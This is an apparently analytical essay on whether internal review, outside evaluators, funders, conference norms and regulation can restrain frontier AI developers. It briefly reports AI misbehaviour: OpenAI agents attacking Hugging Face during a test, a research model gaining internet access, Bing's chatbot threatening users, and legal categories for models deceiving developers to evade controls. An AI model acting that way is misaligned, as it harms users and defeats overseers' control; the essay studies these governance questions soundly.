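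Researchers suggest more often than companies do that developers withhold information to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. If lawsuits discourage disclosure, we would expect companies to share little about their training data, and they scored an average of only 15 percent on questions about its properties. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source AI.

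A company shouldn't fear a lawsuit over data it has paid to use, yet only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. Confidential contracts are a weak excuse, since Wan and colleagues generally gave the point to companies that clearly explained that a contract prevented disclosure. Companies may instead worry that listing their deals would help other copyright owners demand payment. Copyright also can't explain why companies disclose so little about computing power or how people use their models. It is a poor explanation for the recent fall in disclosure too, because companies disclosed little about data in all three editions.

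The last common reason is that disclosure would help attackers. Google said details about its training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful text where the company collects data. That is a sensible reason to withhold a list of websites, but not the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, so they evidently saw little danger in discussing even security in general terms.

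None of these reasons explains why only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. Publishing the prompts for a maths test would reveal nothing about copyrighted books and wouldn't help an attacker. Other companies may be withholding this material because outsiders who repeat the tests might get lower scores.

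## Can internal review hold back a company that wants to scale?

People inside a company can see the training data, test results and prompts that it keeps from everyone else, so internal review should be the best-informed check on scaling. But that knowledge doesn't help much if reviewers can only give advice.

### Who can stop a release

In an ethics or launch review, specialists examine a product before customers get it. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some boards also have a safety committee.

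The last form of review is an ownership structure that limits investors' power. In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its board. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

| Form of review | Who can stop a release | On what evidence | Who can overrule them |
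|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or launch review | Usually a product manager or executive, on a reviewer's advice | An assessment of the product's likely harms | More senior executives |
| Anthropic's safety framework (2025 version) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Capability tests and reports on safeguards | The board |
| OpenAI's safety framework (2025 version) | Executives, advised by a group of safety staff | Capability tests and reports on safeguards | The board's safety committee |
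| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, even if the framework would allow the release | Mostly what the company tells it | The foundation's board, which appoints its members |
| Anthropic's trust | Nobody directly, but the trustees choose directors | Mostly what the company tells them | A large enough majority of shareholders, who can change the trust |
| OpenAI's foundation | Nobody directly, but it can replace the company's directors | Mostly what the company tells it | Nobody formally |

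The bodies with the most formal power know the least about any particular model because they depend on executives for information. Replacing a director also takes too long to stop a launch that is a week away.

Formal power also has practical limits. OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

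### Ethics staff and product deadlines

The best evidence on launch review is now dated. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, most with current or former ethics staff at technology companies and four with people who worked on machine learning but not on ethics. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

Most ethics staff found product teams friendly, but the teams still didn't make time for their work. One former employee recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the money and staff that a fairness evaluation would need. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Consultations went better when they happened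 at the design stage.

Performance targets caused a similar problem. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that restricting an AI product would cost less than leaving it unrestricted, but he never saw evidence that strong. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach is sensible, but it works only when making a product fairer also makes it better.

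Companies also reorganised so often that ethics staff lost the relationships they relied on. The intern had three bosses in three months.

Few of these companies had a formal process for stopping a product, so they relied on individuals who were willing to speak up. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistle-blower without protection. Ali and colleagues thought speaking up was riskiest for people from marginalised groups, and many interviewees mentioned what had happened to Timnit Gebru at Google.

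A few interviewees said their companies had stronger rules, requiring an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for any sensitive use, but this was rare. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The sample could therefore be missing the worst cases or include too many people with a grievance. The deadlines participants described came from ordinary product cycles, mostly before the race to release chatbots. So scaling didn't make launch review weak, though it has given companies more reason to hurry.

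### How Anthropic's framework changed

A safety framework is partly an attempt to settle these arguments in advance. The company decides what it will do when a model becomes dangerous, so that nobody has to win the argument in the week before a launch.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

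But the company that writes such a policy can also change it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them dated February 2026 or later.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was the biggest change. Anthropic separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Those plans centred on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, some of which would have outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

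Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause development on its own. Mowshowitz recounts that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed this among criticisms of the company, and that Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leaders whom this promise is meant to restrain therefore decide whether its conditions apply.

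A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is a real argument for the change. But a promise that depends on what rivals do gives a safety team the least support when competition is strongest.

Months later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The policy counts either observed or expected progress, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Without the old promise, meeting the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop on its own.

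### OpenAI's framework and its pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That promise rules out matching the least careful company, but one careless company could still lead all developers with such a clause to lower their safeguards to slightly above its own level.

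In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It continued to use the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and noted that the two documents might define catastrophic risk differently.

Rules about releases can't prevent an accident that happens before release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. Calvin's list includes a related complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally.

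On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also admitted that its safety rules were out of date. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

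In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It said a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reported that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

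These pauses slowed the company down, and they show that OpenAI can hold itself back, but not that anyone inside OpenAI could hold it back against its executives' wishes. The executives acted after something had gone wrong, and they decided when to start again.

The new reviews could matter more than the pauses if the reviewers can refuse approval. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, in which a team has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. In Ali and colleagues' study, by contrast, the intern's company would carry on unless he could prove that it shouldn't.

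### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also let outsiders check its work. METR, the independent evaluator, published three reviews of the company in October and November 2026, with different levels of access.

| Subject of the review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (October 20) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it, though it did neither | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
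| Risks from automated research (November 5) | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July |
| Speed of research (November 5) | Internal data on models, chips and staff, plus about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information, which it did extensively | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |

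The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was fairly light. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

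One difficulty is that the Risk Report's argument depends on verbal judgements. Anthropic claimed, for instance, that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment existed, the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Two readers could agree with both claims and still disagree about the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. If one takes the phrases to mean 2 percent and 70 percent, that chance is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent. If the other takes them to mean 10 percent and 55 percent, it is 4.5 percent, more than seven times as high.

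METR studied the speed of research much more closely, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

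METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which important kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of the case on trust.

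Companies seem more willing to publish evidence about some risks than others. METR said it had no important redactions to report beyond those noted in the text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is more useful to rivals, so an outside check on scaling meets more secrecy than a check on misbehaving agents.

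Access did let METR notice something outsiders could not have seen. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a lot, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said more than two was plausible. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

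The figures are too uncertain to show whether the true number is slightly below or slightly above two. A threshold in that range restrains a company only if the company has to act when it might have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic acknowledged meeting its threshold, but on the basis of future models.

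The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, but doesn't prove it. A case from earlier in the year is clearer. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and later expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. In both cases METR influenced what Anthropic told the public, which is easier than influencing what it trains.

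### How independent are the evaluators?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models, mostly for data analysis. Several other large developers have also given METR access and tokens. The access is probably worth more than the tokens. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite, even if the company doesn't pay it.

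People also move between AI companies and outside evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Someone like him knows where to look for problems, but may find it harder to criticise former colleagues.

METR's conclusions don't read like favours, though. It disagreed with the public version of Anthropic's report on a point that mattered to investors and rivals. Its staff also hadn't expected to find much acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so they weren't simply confirming their own fears.

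The terms have improved as well. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But the November redactions showed that reviewers who are free to publish a conclusion may not be free to publish the evidence for it.

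Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Even a perfectly independent evaluator therefore has to rely on judgement, and other researchers can challenge that judgement only if they can see what it is based on.

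Anthropic's August Risk Report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of its misalignment assessment. This is a much more serious conflict of interest than a few free tokens.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Staff can also hold a company back by refusing to work for it. In an open letter published on October 8 in Transformer, an AI news site, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He argued that the companies' safety efforts weren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

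Bengio accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. Insiders can also speak out without resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic did so by endorsing his warning. Outside evaluators also need well-informed people to interview, and METR would learn less from its next 15 conversations if everyone who worried about safety left.

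Much depends on who would fill the job. Suppose a researcher does one unit of useful safety work inside a company, a replacement would do r units, and the researcher could do k units elsewhere. Leaving increases the total if

r + k > 1

If the replacement would be 70 percent as useful, leaving helps as long as the researcher's outside work is worth more than 30 percent of the old job. If the company would leave the post empty, the outside work has to be worth more than the old job. A large exodus would make good replacements harder to find, so a hundred people leaving together could do harm even if one person leaving alone would help.

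Bengio would probably object to counting the inside work as a full unit. If its main effect is to speed up the next model's release, it is worth less than one unit and could even be harmful. That effect is plausible for some work on human feedback, which also improves the product, but much less plausible for investigations of containment failures.

He also has a stake in the argument, because his non-profit needs staff and could hire people who leave. LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design, received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That money makes outside work more attractive than it was a few years ago. But Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure are worth roughly 2,000 times as much, so research that needs frontier-scale training is still hard to do anywhere else.

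Neither option gives one researcher much control over a launch. OpenAI's staff reversed the board's firing of the chief executive in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. Only current employees can make a similar threat over an unsafe training run, but it would put far more pressure on a company than a series of individual resignations.

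## Can funders and research norms protect neglected work?

Staff who leave a frontier developer to do safety work elsewhere need funding. Governments and charities can fund research that companies neglect, and they can attach conditions to their grants. Conferences can set conditions too, because academics want to publish there. But a company with large revenues that keeps its research secret can avoid both kinds of conditions.

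### Reserving a third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their list of neglected problems includes overseeing models that can fool their testers, explaining how models work, reducing bias, measuring dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse. They argued that bigger models alone wouldn't solve these problems. Many had received so little attention that extra money might bring progress.

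A third would be more than five times the 6 percent of research and development compute that Anthropic estimated for safety in July 2026.

It also matters what a company cuts to make room. Starting from the allocation in Gan's model, a developer could raise safety to a third of research compute in two ways:

| Use of compute | At the start | If capability research pays | If customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
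| Capability research | 50% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 18.3% | 25% |
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Safety's share of research compute | 9% | 33% | 33% |

Both would satisfy the rule, but only the first would slow capability research.

Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, by how much risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers. The compute should come from customers if the company can quickly switch its research chips to serving them once it has finished developing its most advanced models, because delaying research would then postpone a large improvement in service. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well. The choice also depends on how much compute already goes to research. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other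 than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that cutting capability research removes more risk for the same loss of service.

A fixed share is easy to evade because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Suppose a company with a $900 million research budget spends $60 million on safety and has to raise that to $300 million. If it relabels $200 million of existing work on human feedback as safety research, it needs to find only $40 million more. An auditor would struggle to call this dishonest, since researchers originally developed that method for safety.

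The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government make companies publish the code and results from compute reserved for safety research, with limited exceptions, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The reserved share might start at 5 percent of all compute and later rise to 25 percent.

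A publication requirement might also lead a company's researchers to study systems unlike the ones it runs, because the company wouldn't want to use secret production code in experiments it had to publish. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. It also expects some of the safety work to improve capabilities. In its modelling, reserving 25 percent of compute for safety helps capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to them directly.

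The think tank IFP proposes a rule that would take effect once automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the risky activities into safety work or new applications.

Bengio and colleagues could ask companies to reserve a third but not require it. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent to its Superalignment team shows that a voluntary share can offer little protection when the company defines it and nobody audits it.

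### The Human Genome Project's 5 percent

The best precedent for reserving a share of research funding comes from genetics. In 1988, James Watson, who led the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). In 1993, Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, the project's other main sponsor, reserved 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials because the department had no such fund.

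The advantage of a percentage is that the money grows with the science budget. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which runs the programme, reports in *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* that the programme's annual budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to over $18 million in 2014. By fiscal year 2023 it was $23.53 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

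The programme has also lasted, and NHGRI (2026) proposed renewing its grants with only minor changes. But advisers quoted in an NHGRI council update (2026) felt the institute needed to tell researchers that it still valued and funded this work. They also wanted clearer guidance on the administration's priorities, especially for research on health disparities. A legal minimum can protect the total budget from political pressure without protecting every subject within it.

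The money helped create an academic field, with more than 500 projects by 2014 and thousands of publications. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* credits the field with several policy changes, and Dolan and colleagues mention a draft law on genetic privacy. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the reserved share.

Critics complained mostly about independence. In 1996, Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference in its budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have some limits. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95 percent on mapping genes and 5 percent on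 the social consequences, and suggested an equal split.

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises a different criticism from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thought the programme paid too much attention to the social consequences of genetic research and did too little to steer the research itself. Watson seems to have wanted protection from the programme as much as advice. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, he said, "It kept us from being attacked."

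An AI developer could likewise spend a third of its budget on safety and ignore what its researchers found. The genome rule also applied only to public money, so it did not bind Celera, the company that raced the public project to sequence the genome.

### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Funders can try to steer research directly by making applicants think about harm. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to focus on benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention risks. Even asking about risks may not be enough. When one funder asked applicants to list environmental, health, societal and other impacts, very few discussed the environment and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively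 minor risks, such as laboratory safety.

Stanford University introduced a more demanding process in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI releases their grants. Ordinary university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and US rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of the knowledge it produces. The Stanford review covers those effects, in four steps:

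1. Applicants write a short statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel of academics from many fields.
3. At least two panel members comment on each proposal.
4. The panel clears the project or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, then makes a recommendation. The institute has the final say.

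In its first year, the panel reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked all the large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every project.

One team planned to build AI tutors. The panel saw that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to consult experts on educational equity and test the system with diverse groups. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which employers could use for surveillance. The panel approved the project on a weaker promise that the team would explain in its papers why its privacy protections matter.

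Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. Because the sample was small, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval for that figure, from 37 to 77 percent. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name something concrete they had changed, although six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work.

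The panel raised risks that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. But nobody compared these projects with similar ones that skipped the review. Some applicants had also chosen the grant programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics.

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). It found a risk of bias in 80 percent of the institute's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 percent. The review was still required in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, all to Stanford researchers.

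A much larger funder, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, checked the ethics of every proposal it considered funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. So a bigger version of Stanford's review seems feasible, at least for public grants.

The review's power depends on how much applicants want the money. Stanford HAI reports that 272 teams competed for grants in the 2025 round and 29 won. A $75,000 grant won't persuade a company that has leased hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing infrastructure to redesign a training run. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach similar conditions when they allocate staff. A frontier developer could also withhold chips for a large experiment until reviewers were satisfied, though its executives could drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

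### Does outside money add to company spending?

Funders can also pay for safety work outside the companies, as Canada and Germany have promised to do at Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. How much this adds depends partly on how companies respond. If a funder spends G, and companies cut their own spending on the same work by a fraction d of that amount, total spending rises by

G × (1 − d)

If d is 0.4, for example, $10 million in grants adds only $6 million. But d could also be negative, if grants produce discoveries that companies then spend their own money to develop.

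The value of d for AI safety is unknown, but it is probably highest for work that companies would have paid for anyway. Delaney and colleagues warn funders against duplicating company research and suggest making different bets. A grant for better human feedback might only save a company money, while a grant for studying how AI agents interact is less likely to replace company spending because companies have little incentive to do that research.

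The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had somewhat different priorities. Six of the ten areas they rated most promising involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, which companies already have a commercial reason to develop. Outside money could still help, since an independent tester can report results that a company would rather not publish. These rankings are rough, though, because only three or four people rated some of the leading areas.

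The experts also considered eight other areas very important but too difficult to advance much with $10 million over two years. Some involved security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting supply chains, and others involved understanding how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for the security work. They also want funders to subsidise outside researchers' access to frontier models. Subsidies would help researchers who can't afford access, but not those whom a company turns away.

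Governments could reach companies that would never apply for a grant by offering prizes or promising to buy a safety technology if someone develops it. Bengio and colleagues suggest both. But the reward would have to be large compared with what a company could earn by using the same staff and chips to build a more capable model.

### Rules at conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. The following year, it replaced this statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether authors have discussed negative effects on society. Reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics specialists.

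These rules cover everyone who submits a paper, but Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences enforce them only at the end of a project. By then, researchers have chosen their data and methods. If an author realises that a dataset leaves out a group of people, adding a sentence about it is much easier than collecting new data.

The rules also make it harder to measure whether researchers care about harm. Almost none of the influential pre-2020 papers that Birhane and colleagues sampled mentioned harm. Once a conference requires authors to discuss it, a paper can mention harm even if its authors didn't think about it until they were about to submit.

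A shift in what researchers study would be better evidence of change. Safety papers have become much more common, but responsible AI's overall share of papers at general conferences has stayed flat. The flat share doesn't prove the rules failed, because an author could make a project less harmful without changing its subject.

Conference rules reach some companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. But a company that expects awkward questions about a project can publish it in a blog post instead or keep it secret, and industry's share of conference papers has already fallen. A conference that made its rules much stricter might lose the company research it most wanted to influence.

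Organisers may also be reluctant to confront the companies. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

### Model cards and public rankings

Documentation norms have had more influence on companies. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that would report, among other things, how well a model worked for different groups of people. Frontier developers now routinely publish model or system cards, even for models they never describe at a conference.

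But the companies have followed the format more closely than its original purpose. Recent system cards are very long, yet developers still report few results on standard responsible AI benchmarks.

There is also no strong norm that companies should explain their failures. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft patched the problems without publishing a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. Such a report could have helped other developers avoid the same mistakes, but it would also have been bad publicity.

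Public rankings are meant to discourage AI companies from withholding information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades leading developers on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what they disclose. Neither index needs a company's permission, and a bad result can embarrass a company in front of customers and potential recruits.

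There is some evidence that ranking companies makes them more transparent, since some disclosed more in 2025 after seeing their initial scores on the transparency index. Safety is harder to rank because outsiders can't see much of what a company does, so a ranking may reflect well-written policies more than careful work. A company can also decide that a poor score does it little harm, and a much smaller share of companies agreed to submit reports to the transparency index in 2025 than in 2024.

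## Can regulation make neglected work compulsory?

A company can ignore a bad ranking more easily than a fine. A law can also bind every competitor in a market at once, which no company policy, grant or conference rule can do. Legislators have four main tools, and each suits a different cause of neglect.

| What the law does | Problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a minimum for every developer | A careful company loses ground to careless rivals | Some rivals are beyond its reach |
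| Forces disclosure | Outsiders can't see safety and fairness work, so they can't reward it | Companies publish a lot that nobody can use |
| Makes companies pay for harm | Other people bear most of the cost of an accident | The damage exceeds what the company can pay |
| Requires approval before release | Companies discover dangers after a launch | The accident happens during testing |

A minimum standard deals directly with competition. In the two-team race where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and e and µ are both 1, each team chooses precautions of 0.5. If a law required at least 0.8, both would choose exactly 0.8, because each would still gain by doing less. The risk of disaster would fall from 50 to 20 percent, and neither team would fall behind, because the law would slow both equally.

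Real regulators can't measure precautions on a scale from 0 to 1, so the laws in force for frontier models rely heavily on requiring companies to assess risks and document what they do about them. Casper and colleagues call this process regulation and distinguish it from substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

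### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems by their risks, and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

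A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework and report on each model. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

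The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Commission's AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But Scannell is right that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model online.

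Staffing may be a tighter limit than legal powers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, or about one company per person in the unit. METR needed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks to study the speed of research at Anthropic alone.

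### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets out these main duties:

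| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review it yearly, and publish and justify major changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments from large ones | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
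| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The duty to follow the framework matters most, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But the company still writes the framework, so to drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, it would only have to publish the new version and its reasons.

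The penalties are also small. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The revenue Microsoft hoped to gain from one percentage point of the search market works out to about $1 million every four hours. A company that considered only the fine would therefore rarely postpone a launch to avoid it, though it might care more about the publicity.

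SB 53 does little about the secrecy that the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures. Its basic transparency report covers items like a model's languages, intended uses and release date, but not its training data or computing power. Wan and colleagues didn't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects that companies keep most secret, so those subjects will probably stay secret if the law omits them.

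The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to fit any of these three categories. It might fit a fourth, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk.

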